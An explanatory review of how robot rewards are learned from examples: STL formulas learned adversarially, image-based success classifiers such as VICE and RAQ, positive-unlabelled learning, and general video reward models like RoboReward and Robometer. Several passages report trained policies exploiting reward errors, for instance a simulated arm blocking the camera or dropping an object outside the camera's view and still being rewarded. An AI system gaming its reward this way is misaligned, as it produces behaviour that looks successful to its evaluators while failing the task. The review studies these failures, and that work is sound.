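The demonstrations include visits to both regions A and B, but the trained policy goes to B from every starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy can't raise its robustness by choosing different regions for different starts. The robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two parts' robustness values, so visiting one region is enough.

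Each of the policy's runs is acceptable, so this isn't a false positive. The policy differs from the expert only in how often it does each thing, which the formula can't express because it is evaluated on one trace at a time. A discriminator that estimates densities would respond to that difference. Suppose the expert visits each region in half of its runs while the policy always goes to B. The best such discriminator would give a visit to B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and a visit to A a score of 1, which would draw the next policy towards A.

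This doesn't matter if the goal is to have a robot do the task, because one good route is enough. But the stopping rule can then end the loop with a policy that is still easy to tell from the expert by looking at many runs together.

### A car that has to guess at a pedestrian

The second study uses Carla, a driving simulator. The learner's car approaches an unmarked crosswalk in fog, and another car ahead of it in the next lane blocks its view. The learner has to infer whether anyone is crossing from the other car, which brakes for a pedestrian and otherwise keeps going.

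The data set contains 800 traces of 58 time steps each. Half include a pedestrian, and each half has 200 traces of good driving and 200 of bad. In the good traces, the learner's car stops when the other car stops, and keeps its speed when the other car doesn't slow down. In the bad traces, it stops for no reason or fails to slow for the pedestrian.

After the first round, the policy had a fault that none of the 400 recorded negatives showed. When there was a pedestrian, the car did stop, but it had been driving so fast that it came to rest a long way ahead of the other car. The other car stops just before the crosswalk, so the learner's car had probably overrun it. These traces entered the data as negatives, and after three rounds the formula was

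$$\begin{aligned}&\bigl(\Box_{[45,47]}(v_o>2.35)\wedge\Box_{[20,57]}(v>1.31)\wedge\Box_{[24,46]}(v<5.55)\bigr)\\ \vee\ &\bigl(\Diamond_{[42,55]}(v_o<2.94)\wedge\Diamond_{[20,57]}(v<0.01)\wedge\Box_{[24,46]}(v<5.55)\bigr)\end{aligned}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the learner's car and $v_o$ that of the other car, in distance units per time step. The upper line covers driving without a pedestrian. If the other car stays above 2.35 from step 45 to step 47, the learner's car must stay above 1.31 from step 20 to the end. The lower line covers the pedestrian. If the other car falls below 2.94 at some step from 42 to 55, the learner's car must be practically stationary at some step from 20 onwards. Both lines also require it to stay below 5.55 from step 24 to step 46, and Liu and colleagues attribute this limit to the overrunning cars of the first round.

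The threshold of 0.01 for a full stop may be another effect of the loop. The recorded bad drivers didn't slow down for the pedestrian at all, so a threshold at half their speed would have rejected them, and a preference for wide margins would favour that threshold. One would expect a threshold so close to zero if later policies had slowed almost to a stop and been added to the data as negatives.

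Liu and colleagues then added by hand a general rule that the speed must be above −1 and at most 10 at every step. In their plots, the policy's traces move closer to the demonstrations from round to round. They also ran the final policy in the Carla simulator, where the car's motion is more complicated than in the training equations. One of Carla's own controllers followed the policy's output, and the car stopped for the pedestrian.

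### Substituting other drivers into the crosswalk formula

The final formula contains speeds but no positions, so it can't constrain where the car stops. In an invented scene with a pedestrian, the other car slows to 1 unit per step by step 47 and has stopped by step 50. The table gives the exact robustness of several ways of driving for this scene, with the added speed rule included.

| What the learner's car does | Lowest speed, steps 20–57 | Highest speed, steps 24–46 | Robustness |
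|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 5, then brakes and stops with the other car | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Waits until step 20, then drives at 5 to the end | 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Drives at 5, then slows to 0.02 beside the other car | 0.02 | 5 | −0.01 |
| Drives at 5 throughout | 5 | 5 | −1.35 |
| Rolls backwards at 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A car that never moves gets the same score as one that drives properly. So does a car that waits at the start and then drives on without braking for the pedestrian, because the formula requires only one stationary moment, at any time and place. But the formula rejects a car that slows to 0.02 beside the other car, which is effectively stopped.

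A car that rolls backwards gets the highest score. A car that doesn't reverse can score at most 0.01 in this scene, because the threshold for stopping is 0.01 and its speed can't fall below zero. A reversing car has negative speed, so it can score higher. Liu and colleagues assume that the car only moves forward, but neither their equations of motion nor the added rule enforces this. They don't report that their policy ever reversed.

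The formula wrongly accepts a car that never moves, but the policy could hardly exploit this error in this particular training. Without a pedestrian, the car has to be moving faster than 1.31 from step 20 onwards. If the other car hasn't begun to brake by step 20, the policy can't yet know whether there is a pedestrian, so it has to be moving in both cases. The scenes without a pedestrian therefore impose a requirement that the lower line of the formula lacks. Someone who reused the formula for a car that learns about pedestrians earlier, say by radio, would lose that protection.

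Even without a pedestrian, the formula determines the speed only roughly. The car starts from rest, where the speed rule's lower limit of −1 gives a robustness of 1, so no trace can score higher. Every steady speed between 2.31 and 4.55 reaches this maximum, as long as the other car is fast enough. Between steps 20 and 42, a car at the slowest of these speeds covers about 51 units, and one at the fastest covers about 100. Both have the same score when the other car brakes, though they are in very different places.

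Substituting values into the formula also makes the loop's main success look less complete. The speed limit of 5.55 applies to only 23 of the 58 steps. Before step 24, the car can drive at 9 without lowering its score if it slows down in time. Ten early steps at 9 instead of 5 put it 40 units further along the road, so it could still stop far ahead of the other car. The fault in the first round was where the car stopped, but the formula excludes it by limiting speed. That was enough to reject the cars that had shown the fault so far. Signal Temporal Logic could have expressed the missing requirement directly, for example as a maximum distance between the two cars at step 57, and the network's inputs included both positions.

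Replayed traffic causes a different gap. In every recorded trace, the other car meets the conditions set for it in exactly one of the two lines. If it instead drove at 5 until step 47 and then braked hard for a pedestrian, stopping by step 55, it would meet those conditions in both lines, and the learner's car could satisfy either. Driving on at a steady 4 would score 1, while stopping would score 0.01. More rounds would not reveal this, because the loop generates new behaviour only for the learner's car.

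These substitutions concern the formula, which accepts much more behaviour than the trained policy produces. They don't show that the policy drives badly, and according to Liu and colleagues, it ended up close to the demonstrations. But a new policy trained on the same formula could turn out worse.

### Correcting and reusing the formula

An advantage of the method is that anyone can do this check with pencil and paper, while the same gaps would be much harder to find in an ordinary neural discriminator. Someone who notices that the obstacle is missing from the robot formula can add a condition that keeps the robot a certain distance from it, as Liu and colleagues did with the speed rule. But that person has to know what the expert was avoiding and read the formula closely enough to see that it isn't there.

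Liu and colleagues tested one such reuse by supposing that roadworks had lowered the speed limit to 4, which the expert in the recordings exceeds. They replaced 10 with 4 in the added rule and retrained the policy, which then kept to the new limit and still followed the learned formula. Copying the recorded drivers couldn't have achieved this. But the test was fairly safe, because a lower limit shrinks the set of accepted behaviours. At a maximum of 4, the car can no longer speed in the early steps, which closes most of the gap that let it overrun the crosswalk. Raising the limit or moving the crosswalk would have been a harder test of what the formula leaves out.

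### How strong the evidence is

Both studies are simulations that depend on known equations of motion. Liu and colleagues leave systems with unknown dynamics to future work. They don't measure how loose either formula is, for instance by testing it on faults that the loop didn't produce.

The 2024 paper also has no statistical comparison with training without generated negatives, though the crosswalk study contains an informal one. The first-round formula in that study used only recorded data, so the first policy is what one would get without the loop. The difference between that policy and the final one is good evidence that generated negatives can remove a fault nobody had recorded. But the evidence is plots of sampled traces, with no count of how often the car overran and no repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the loop finds such faults. The robot study has no such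 comparison, because its first formula already depended on negatives from a random policy.

The peer-reviewed version, *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes the reuse step as adjusting the formula and fine-tuning the policy. It still relies on simulations, and no other group seems to have published a test of the loop.

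Related work has improved both the learning of formulas and the control of robots. *TLINet* (2024) presents another network that learns STL formulas. It can be trained with standard gradient methods, which might replace the computationally heavy search. In *Temporal logic robot control using machine learning*, Liu (2024) notes that policies trained for high robustness usually satisfy their formula but come with no guarantee. For formulas given in advance, his thesis adds a mathematical safeguard, the control barrier function, which ensures that the robot's movements satisfy the formula. With a learned formula, such a guarantee would only be as good as the formula, so a car that never moves would pass if the formula allowed it.

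## Robot success classifiers trained from camera images

The crosswalk formula used speeds and positions from a simulator. A robot in an ordinary room often has little more than a camera, and it is hard to write a formula that determines from pixels whether a mug is standing on a coaster. Engineers can instead train a neural network on labelled images to estimate the probability that the task is done, and use that estimate as the policy's reward.

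A success classifier that uses camera images can also give false positives when the camera's view is limited or blocked. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm using a reward model that worked from images. In a lifting task, the arm dropped the object and still got a high reward because the gripper was out of the camera's view. In a task that involved stacking two cubes, the arm learned to block the camera's view of all the objects.

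### From an image to a reward

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) requires only examples of the finished task from the user. Each positive example is a picture of an outcome, such as a mug on a coaster, instead of a full expert demonstration. Providing these pictures is much less work than steering a robot arm through the task, but the classifier learns nothing about how the robot should reach the outcome.

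If $p(y=1\mid s)$ is the classifier's estimate that image $s$ shows success, the reward is its logarithm:

$$r(s) = \log p(y=1 \mid s)$$

An estimate of 1% gives a reward of −4.6, 10% gives −2.3 and 90% gives −0.1. The robot therefore gains a lot from small improvements when it is far from success. Adding these rewards over an attempt gives the logarithm of the probability that the task is done at every step, so the robot does best by finishing early and leaving the mug where it is.

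This guidance works only if the estimate rises gradually as the robot gets closer, but neural networks often jump from one answer to the other. Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier by also training it on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. Blending helped a lot on two of their three simulated tasks and hurt slightly on the third.

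### Four ways to get the labels

In 2019, Singh and colleagues compared classifiers that differed mainly in where their labels came from:

- The naive classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled images before the policy starts training, and never changes afterwards.
- VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, starts with success images only. It labels everything the policy encounters as negative and keeps retraining the classifier.
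- RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries) starts like the naive classifier. At fixed intervals it also asks the user to label one recent image, which then joins the training data.
- VICE-RAQ takes its negatives from the policy, as VICE does, and also asks the user.

VICE is an adversarial method, so one would expect its discriminator to end up at one half for everything, with no boundary left. Fu and colleagues avoid this in theory by building the policy into the discriminator:

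$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $f$ is what the network learns. When $D$ reaches one half, $e^f$ equals $\pi$, which still varies between actions. So $f$, which is the policy's reward, can still rank behaviour when $D$ no longer can. But this argument assumes plenty of data. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE typically used around 50,000 success examples when it worked from images.

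### Which image to ask about

When labels are hard to get, a common rule is to request a label for the example the classifier is least certain about, where its estimate is closest to 50%. Singh and colleagues got poor results with this rule and better results with the one mentioned earlier, which is to request a label for the image the classifier rates highest.

Suppose the classifier gives a 50% chance of success to an image of a mug standing half on the coaster, and 97% to an image of a mug standing next to it. The second image is a false positive, and the policy will move towards it because its reward is −0.03, against −0.69 for the first. Asking the user to label the second image exposes this error, while a label for the first would improve the classifier's accuracy but would not correct this error. If the highest-rated image turns out to show a real success, the user has supplied a positive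 example, which is harder to get than another failure.

Under this rule, if the classifier wrongly rejects one of several good slots on a bookshelf, the robot will never ask about that slot. This does little harm as long as the policy can use another slot, but the learned specification stays too tight.

In VICE-RAQ, every image the policy produces already counts as a negative, so a query changes something only when the user answers "yes", which adds the image to the positives. Unlike the queries in RAQ, these queries can't remove false positives.

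### Three tasks on a real robot

Singh and colleagues tested all four methods on a real robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The policy saw only camera images. For each task, the user provided 80 success images and then answered queries: 25 for pushing, 50 for draping and 75 for the bookshelf. These queries covered less than half a percent of the robot's time steps. Training took between one and a half and four hours, and each result comes from ten trials.

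| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Naive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten trials are enough to tell a 100% success rate from 0%, but not to tell 100% from 60% with confidence. If two policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 100% and 60% would turn up about 9% of the time. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 69% to 100% for a policy that succeeds in all ten trials, and from 26% to 88% for one that succeeds in six.

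The bigger problem is that the ten trials seem to come from a single trained policy for each method and task, so they measure how good that policy is, and a second training run might have gone differently. In simulation, where the researchers trained each method five times per task, RAQ and VICE both opened a door in some runs and failed in others. VICE also solved the simulated pushing task in all five runs, yet scored 0% on the real one. The table therefore supports the claim that VICE-RAQ was the most dependable of the four methods, which the simulations confirm, but it can't show whether RAQ or VICE is better.

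A run can also fail because the reward gives the policy too little guidance, rather than because the policy exploited a false positive. The simulations included a policy that got the true reward, but only on success. On the door task, it failed in almost every run, presumably because it rarely succeeded by accident and so rarely received any reward to learn from. Some of the naive classifier's zero success rates could have the same cause, and success rates alone don't show whether a reward is wrong or gives too little guidance.

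### When successes are labelled as failures

VICE's negative examples include the policy's own successes, so once the robot puts the mug on the coaster in half of its attempts, half of the new negatives are mislabelled.

These labels do little damage in the ideal case, where there are as many positives as negatives, successes look the same in both, and the discriminator is optimal. If a share $q$ of the policy's outcomes are successes, the discriminator gives a success the score $1/(1+q)$. This is 1 when the policy always fails, 0.67 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.5 when it always succeeds. A failure always scores 0, because none of the positives are failures. The reward for success therefore shrinks as the policy improves, but it stays higher than the reward for failure.

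The damage comes from having few positives and a flexible network. With 80 success images, the network can find some detail that those images share and the policy's own images lack, perhaps the light on the afternoon when the user took them. If it classifies by that detail, it makes no apparent errors, but it scores a real success by the policy as low as a failure. Xu and Denil observed this in a simulated lifting task. Their ordinary discriminator kept accepting the expert demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones, because its boundary had tightened around the individual training examples.

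In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured how much mislabelled negatives, which they call "false negatives", harm training. They used a simple grid world in which a simulated agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". In one version of the training, they used the simulator's record of success to remove the agent's successes from the negatives. The agent never saw that record. The table gives success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations, between about 2,000 and 5,500 depending on the task.

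| Task | All attempts as negatives | Successes removed | Swapped instructions and unfinished demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

Removing the wrong labels made a large difference, but with 64 times as many demonstrations the gap was only 1 to 2.5 percentage points, as one would expect if the harm comes from memorising a few positives. Żołna and colleagues write that the ordinary method couldn't solve any of their tasks because of the mislabelling. That is slightly too strong, since the method reached 99.4% on a fourth, simpler task with the largest set, above their 99% threshold for solving a task.

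Perfect success labels are available only in a simulator, so the last column shows a method that doesn't need them. It creates negative examples by pairing an attempt with an instruction the agent wasn't following. For example, an attempt in which the agent walked to the yellow key becomes a negative example for "go to the red ball", even if the agent reached the key efficiently. The method also uses expert demonstrations cut off before the end as near-miss negatives, which need no labelling. On the hardest task this method did better than perfect filtering, so mislabelling can't have been the only problem there. Competent behaviour with the wrong goal may be a more informative negative example than an aimless failure.

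But removing all of the agent's own attempts from the data brings back the old gap. When Żołna and colleagues used only expert demonstrations with swapped instructions, success on the hardest task fell to 53.1% even with the largest set, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary method. They suspect that the agent exploited the discriminator's errors. Adding the unfinished demonstrations raised the figure to 99.6%.

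Żołna and colleagues describe a cruder remedy from earlier work, which leaves the highest-scoring attempts out of the negative examples because they are the most likely to be successes. False positives also score highly, so this can leave uncorrected the same errors that RAQ's queries are meant to find.

VICE-RAQ resolves the ambiguity by asking a person. An image that the user confirms joins the positives, although a copy stays among the negatives. If training draws equally from both sets, the positive copy counts far more, because in the pushing task it would be one of 81 positives but only one of about 6,200 negatives. The confirmed images also come from the robot's own training. If the user had said "yes" to all 25 queries, about a quarter of the positives would have had the same light and camera view as the negatives, and the network could no longer use such details to tell the two sets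 apart. This may explain why so few answers helped so much.

### Treating the policy's attempts as a mixture

Positive-unlabelled learning needs no extra labels. It treats the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and corrects for the successes on average without identifying which attempts succeeded.

Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, give the expected loss, or risk, of a classifier as

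$$R = \eta R_P^{+} + \bigl[R_U^{-} - \eta R_P^{-}\bigr]$$

$R_P^{+}$ is the average loss on the positive examples with the label "correct". $R_U^{-}$ is the average loss on the unlabelled attempts with the label "incorrect", and $R_P^{-}$ is the same for the positive examples. The bracket estimates the loss on the real failures. It starts with the loss on all the unlabelled attempts, which penalises the classifier for accepting successes as well as failures, then subtracts the part due to the successes, estimated from the positive examples.

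Suppose a robot has made 100 attempts to push the mug and 40 succeeded, so $\eta = 0.4$. The loss is 1 for each wrong classification and 0 for each right one. All three rules below accept every success image the user supplied, so $R_P^{+} = 0$ and $R_P^{-} = 1$.

| Rule | Attempts accepted | Loss if all attempts count as bad | Bracket | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | 40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
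| Mug on or near the coaster | 70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Light as in the user's images | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

If all attempts count as bad, the light rule looks perfect and the correct rule looks poor. The bracket is exactly right for the first two rules. The second rule accepts 30 failures, for example, and 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. But the bracket gives the light rule a negative loss, which is impossible for a real loss, and training would choose that rule because its value is low.

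Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace the bracket with zero whenever it is negative. The correct rule and the light rule then tie, so their training algorithm breaks the tie by taking a step backwards when the bracket falls too low, which makes the classifier accept more attempts. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images, the uncorrected version overfitted badly. The corrected version ended with the lowest error on new images, below even that of a classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 real negatives.

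Xu and Denil applied this method to imitation learning. On the lifting task, their policy came close to the expert and learned faster than one trained with a heavily regularised ordinary discriminator. On stacking, it clearly beat that policy but fell short of the expert. On a simple walking task, all the methods did well. These results are averages over five training runs in simulation. Their discriminator accepted all the held-out demonstrations, almost none of the held-out failures, and more of the policy's attempts as the policy improved. Their general formula is the safer starting point for an implementation, because the expert and policy terms look swapped in the version they write out for imitation.

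The method's weak point is that someone has to supply $\eta$. If it is set to 0.5 in the mug example, the bracket for the correct rule is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and training loosens the rule until it accepts about ten failures. At 0.2 the bracket is 0.2, so the classifier can still lower its loss by rejecting real successes. Xu and Denil found that their discriminator classed nearly everything as failure when $\eta$ was too low and nearly everything as success when it was too high, and that 0.5 worked best. The true share rises as the policy learns, but they kept $\eta$ fixed, which they admit isn't strictly correct. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout.

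Even the right $\eta$ determines only how many attempts to accept. The network selects them by learned similarity to the positives, and a mug just off the coaster looks very much like a mug on it. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses two problems that are still being researched, positives that are hard to separate from negatives and data in which one class is much rarer than the other. Most robot training has the second problem in its early stages.

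Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, found that both versions of the formula did notably worse on recorded data from a real robot hand than on simulated walking. They got better accuracy by making negative examples from mismatched situations and actions. However, their classifier only selects good recordings for a policy to copy, so its false positives matter less.

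### Recording near misses by hand

Johannsmeier and Narang returned to a fixed set of labelled images in *PAKT*, published in September 2026. Their robot learns to insert parts, such as a memory module into a computer's mainboard. Before the policy starts training, an operator steers the arm through short runs and holds down a button while the part is properly in place. Frames recorded with the button down are labelled positive and the rest negative, which gives about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives for each task.

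The operator deliberately includes near misses in the training images, such as a part only halfway in, a crooked part, or a module touching the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang say these reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. After training, they freeze the classifier. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the classifier's estimate exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

Because the classifier is frozen, none of the policy's attempts enter its training data, so the policy's successes can't be mislabelled there. The reward function also stays the same while the policy trains. Above the threshold, the policy has no incentive to raise the classifier's estimate, since 0.86 earns the same reward as 0.99. But a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't show whether the robot is getting closer to success, so the robot also needs 20 demonstrations and an operator who takes over when it goes wrong.

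The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of 100 trials on each of four tasks. The memory module result is an average over five training runs, and the others come from one run each. The classifier has the same basic design as the naive classifier that scored 0% on all of Singh and colleagues' tasks, so a fixed set of negatives doesn't always lead to failure. The near misses probably help, but so do the demonstrations, the operator and the narrow setting. The robot already holds the part at the start, and its starting position varies by only 2 centimetres in each direction, so it can't reach many of the states that the classifier might wrongly accept. The experiments compare controllers and ways of guiding the arm but use the same classifier recipe each time, so they don't show how much the near misses contribute.

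The risk is that the policy may find a fault that the operator didn't think to stage and the classifier accepts. It will then receive the full reward for that fault until training ends. An operator who notices can correct the robot's movements, but not the classifier. The button adds a smaller risk, since pressing it a moment early labels a part as a success before it is fully seated. Johannsmeier and Narang give no error rate for the classifier, and they don't say whether a person or the classifier judged the final trials. If the classifier did, any false positives would have counted as successes.

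## General robot reward models trained mostly on successes

Each success classifier in the previous section serves one task, so a new task needs new images and labels. Several groups now train general reward models to avoid that work. Such a model takes a video of a robot and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the mug on the coaster", and scores the robot's behaviour.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that general reward models accept too much bad behaviour because they learn almost entirely from successful runs. Engineers can train a policy to maximise a reward model's scores, or they can leave the policy unchanged, let it propose several actions, and have the robot carry out the one with the best predicted score. Both methods favour high-scoring behaviour, including bad behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly.

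### Why failed runs are scarce

A language model can produce thousands of bad answers in parallel, and people can judge them straight away, but a robot has to carry out its actions before anyone can tell whether they were bad. Each attempt takes time, somebody has to put the objects back, and a bad attempt can damage the robot or its surroundings.

Most failures never reach a public data set. Robots learn mainly by imitation, and people who prepare imitation data filter out failed runs because a policy would copy the mistakes. Companies keep most recordings of safety-critical driving failures private. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used public collection, pools about a million robot runs from many laboratories. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) sampled training data from this collection and gave every sampled run the top score because all were demonstrations.

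### How three models rank real robot runs

A common test of a reward model uses only successful videos and measures whether the model's score rises from frame to frame, so a score that simply increased with time would get a perfect result. Tian and colleagues instead compared reward models with human judgements on 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites choose a task, let different policies attempt it from similar starting positions, and score each run from 0 to 100. For every pair of runs with different human scores, Tian and colleagues added up the model's rewards over each run and checked whether the better run had the higher total, which guessing would get right half the time.

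They tested three models:

- ReWiND learns from successful runs and from negatives made by altering them. Tian and colleagues trained it on Open X-Embodiment.
- GVL prompts a general vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to rate the frames of a video in random order. Here that model was GPT-5.
- Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. It also receives a picture of the finished task.

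The models ordered 72% to 77% of the pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects. Their accuracy was in the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

The reward models may not be the only cause of this decline. If most runs of a hard task fail in similar ways, they are closer in quality and harder to rank. The tool-use result also comes from only 47 tasks with two to six runs each, which gives at most 705 pairs of runs, while picking and placing has 427 tasks.

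The evidence for over-rewarding comes from individual videos, because a wrong ranking doesn't show whether the model scored one run too high or the other too low. In one video, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It lifts the lid and moves it toward the table, but the lid hits the bowl on the way. All three models keep raising the predicted reward during the collision. In another video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

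A lid close to the table normally means the task is nearly done. If a model is trained only on successful runs, nothing in its training teaches it that the bowl's position matters.

### Making negatives out of successes

Since successful videos are plentiful, several groups alter them to produce negatives. Tian and colleagues give ReWiND's training loss for a successful video of $T$ frames and an altered copy as

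$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\bigl(r_t-\tfrac{t}{T}\bigr)^2+\bigl(r_t^-\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward at frame $t$ of the original and $r_t^-$ the prediction for the altered copy. In a ten-frame video of a successful run, the targets are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every frame of the altered copy has a target of zero. The best-known alteration is rewinding, which plays part of the video backwards, so that a robot seems to lift the lid and then put it back.

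Lee and colleagues make negatives in two other ways. One is to keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for its original instruction but a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Żołna and colleagues swapped instructions in a similar way in their grid world, but Lee and colleagues use language models to write new ones for each video. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans four instructions, under which the same video would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. A smaller model, Qwen3, then writes the instructions.

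The other method, clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. If the operator kept recording after finishing the task, a late cut still shows a success and would be wrongly labelled as a negative example. Lee and colleagues therefore use GPT-5 mini to check the score of every altered example against written criteria, and they discard the examples that fail.

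| Alteration | What it can teach | What it leaves out | What the model might learn instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewinding | Undoing progress is bad | Spills and collisions | Backward motion looks unnatural |
| New instruction | The object and the destination matter | Clumsy or unsafe handling | Machine-written instructions mean a low score |
| Clipping | Stopping early is bad | Faults in runs that reach the end | A moving arm means the task is unfinished |

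Every frame of these negatives comes from a competent run, so none shows a lid knocking over a bowl unless a demonstrator happened to do that. Tian and colleagues add that altered successes can't reproduce how real failures develop, as a robot reacts to the results of its own mistakes. RoboReward's scoring criteria also exclude some faults because they consider only the final state. A robot that bumps the bowl without moving it and then puts the lid down properly would get full marks.

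The last column of the table lists risks that come from how the examples are made. A video of nuts flying from a plate back into a cup is easy to recognise as reversed, so a model can reject it without learning anything about spilling. Rewinding can also produce mislabelled negatives, since a reversed video of a robot stirring a pot still shows the robot stirring it.

When videos are paired with new instructions, a reward model could learn to predict the score from the wording alone. Among the Open X-Embodiment examples, a complete video with its original instruction always has a score of 5, and one with a machine-written instruction always has a lower score. Lee and colleagues prompted the language model to match the original style and used the same small model to correct spelling and grammar in the originals. Both steps should make the shortcut harder to use. Clipped videos also help, because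 they pair original instructions with low scores. One could test for the shortcut by training a model on the instructions alone and checking whether it predicts the scores.

### How RoboReward performed

Lee and colleagues trained two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 examples. Of their 2,831 test examples, 1,000 are ordinary RoboArena runs and the rest come from Open X-Embodiment. They measured each model's error as the average distance between its score and the label on the five-point scale. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.665, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. A person checked every test example while GPT-5 mini's reasoning was on the screen, so the labels may lean towards that model's judgement.

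They also retrained the smaller model without some of the altered examples. The table adds its error before any training.

| Training data for the smaller model | Error on the whole test set | Error on RoboArena runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena runs | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with new instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with new instructions and clips | 0.845 | 0.806 |

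Training without altered examples left the model worse on the whole test set than before. All its Open X-Embodiment examples had the top score, so it could do well in training by giving that score to anything from those robots. Adding altered examples corrected this but made no real difference on the RoboArena runs, where the failures are genuine. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general model needs altered examples because RoboArena covers only one type of robot. That is plausible, but the negatives from other robots in the test set were made in the same way as the altered training examples, so the test can't show how well the model would recognise real failures on those robots.

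A trial on a real robot arm was more encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained policies using the larger model's scores as the reward, and ran each trained policy 20 times. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. The success rates were 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards, and 10% and 45% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, gave them. The trial didn't include a version of RoboReward trained without altered examples, so it doesn't show how much those examples contributed.

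### Showing a model real failures

Tian and colleagues tried adding real failures to GVL's prompt. They first added only a text summary of the task's common failures, which a language model had written from the evaluators' comments. This helped little or not at all. They then added frames from real failed runs, and ordering accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing. Failures at these tasks are usually easy to see, for example when the robot grabs the wrong object. The frames didn't help on tool use.

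The third step added a reward for every moment of the failed run, to show where the score should drop. RoboArena has only one human score for each run, so Tian and colleagues constructed these labels with GVL. They used it to score a pair of runs ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores of the worse run as the example. Accuracy on tool use and pouring then rose by about 10%. In one video, the model lowered its reward when the robot dropped a wiper, which it had not done with text and frames alone.

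The gains may partly come from overlap between the examples and the test data. The examples came from the same RoboArena tasks as the test, and the paper describes no step that kept the example runs out of the evaluation, though it does describe such a step for the goal pictures given to Robo-Dopamine. If some of the example pairs were also test pairs, the prompt contained information about their correct order.

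Tian and colleagues also didn't retrain any model. Their experiment shows that GPT-5 can make some use of a few failures in its prompt. Finding that a reward model improves when failures are added to its training data would be stronger evidence.

### Learning from comparisons with failed runs

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, did train on failures. The data set for Robometer, the reward model from the drawer experiment described earlier, has over a million runs, including many failed ones. In a successful run, the share of time elapsed is a reasonable progress score, but a failed run has no obvious score, for example after the robot has spilled the nuts.

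Robometer therefore learns from comparisons. Given two runs and one instruction, the network learns to pick the run that carries out the instruction better. When one run is a demonstration and the other a failed attempt at the same task, the demonstration is the better one, so the pair needs no further human labelling. Other pairs contrast a run for the right instruction with one for a different instruction, or a normal video with a rewound one. All videos have eight frames, so the network can't use length as a clue. It also learns to predict progress, and for successes the label is the share of time elapsed.

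Liang and colleagues tested three versions on videos from their own collection of 976 new runs, recorded at three institutions. The ranking score in the table is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the model puts runs of the same task in the right order and −1 when it reverses that order.

| Training data | Agreement with frame order in successes | Ranking score | Reward gap between success and failure |
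|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons without failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If no scores are tied, these ranking scores mean that the three versions order about 66%, 77% and 82% of the pairs correctly. More than half of the improvement came from comparisons that needed no failed runs, so learning from altered successes in this way can help a model with real failures. Adding failed runs improved the ranking further, but it also made the data set larger. Scores on the frame-order test barely changed across the three versions.

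In a trial on a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's rewards raised it to 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though training on changed instructions should teach it to recognise that mistake.

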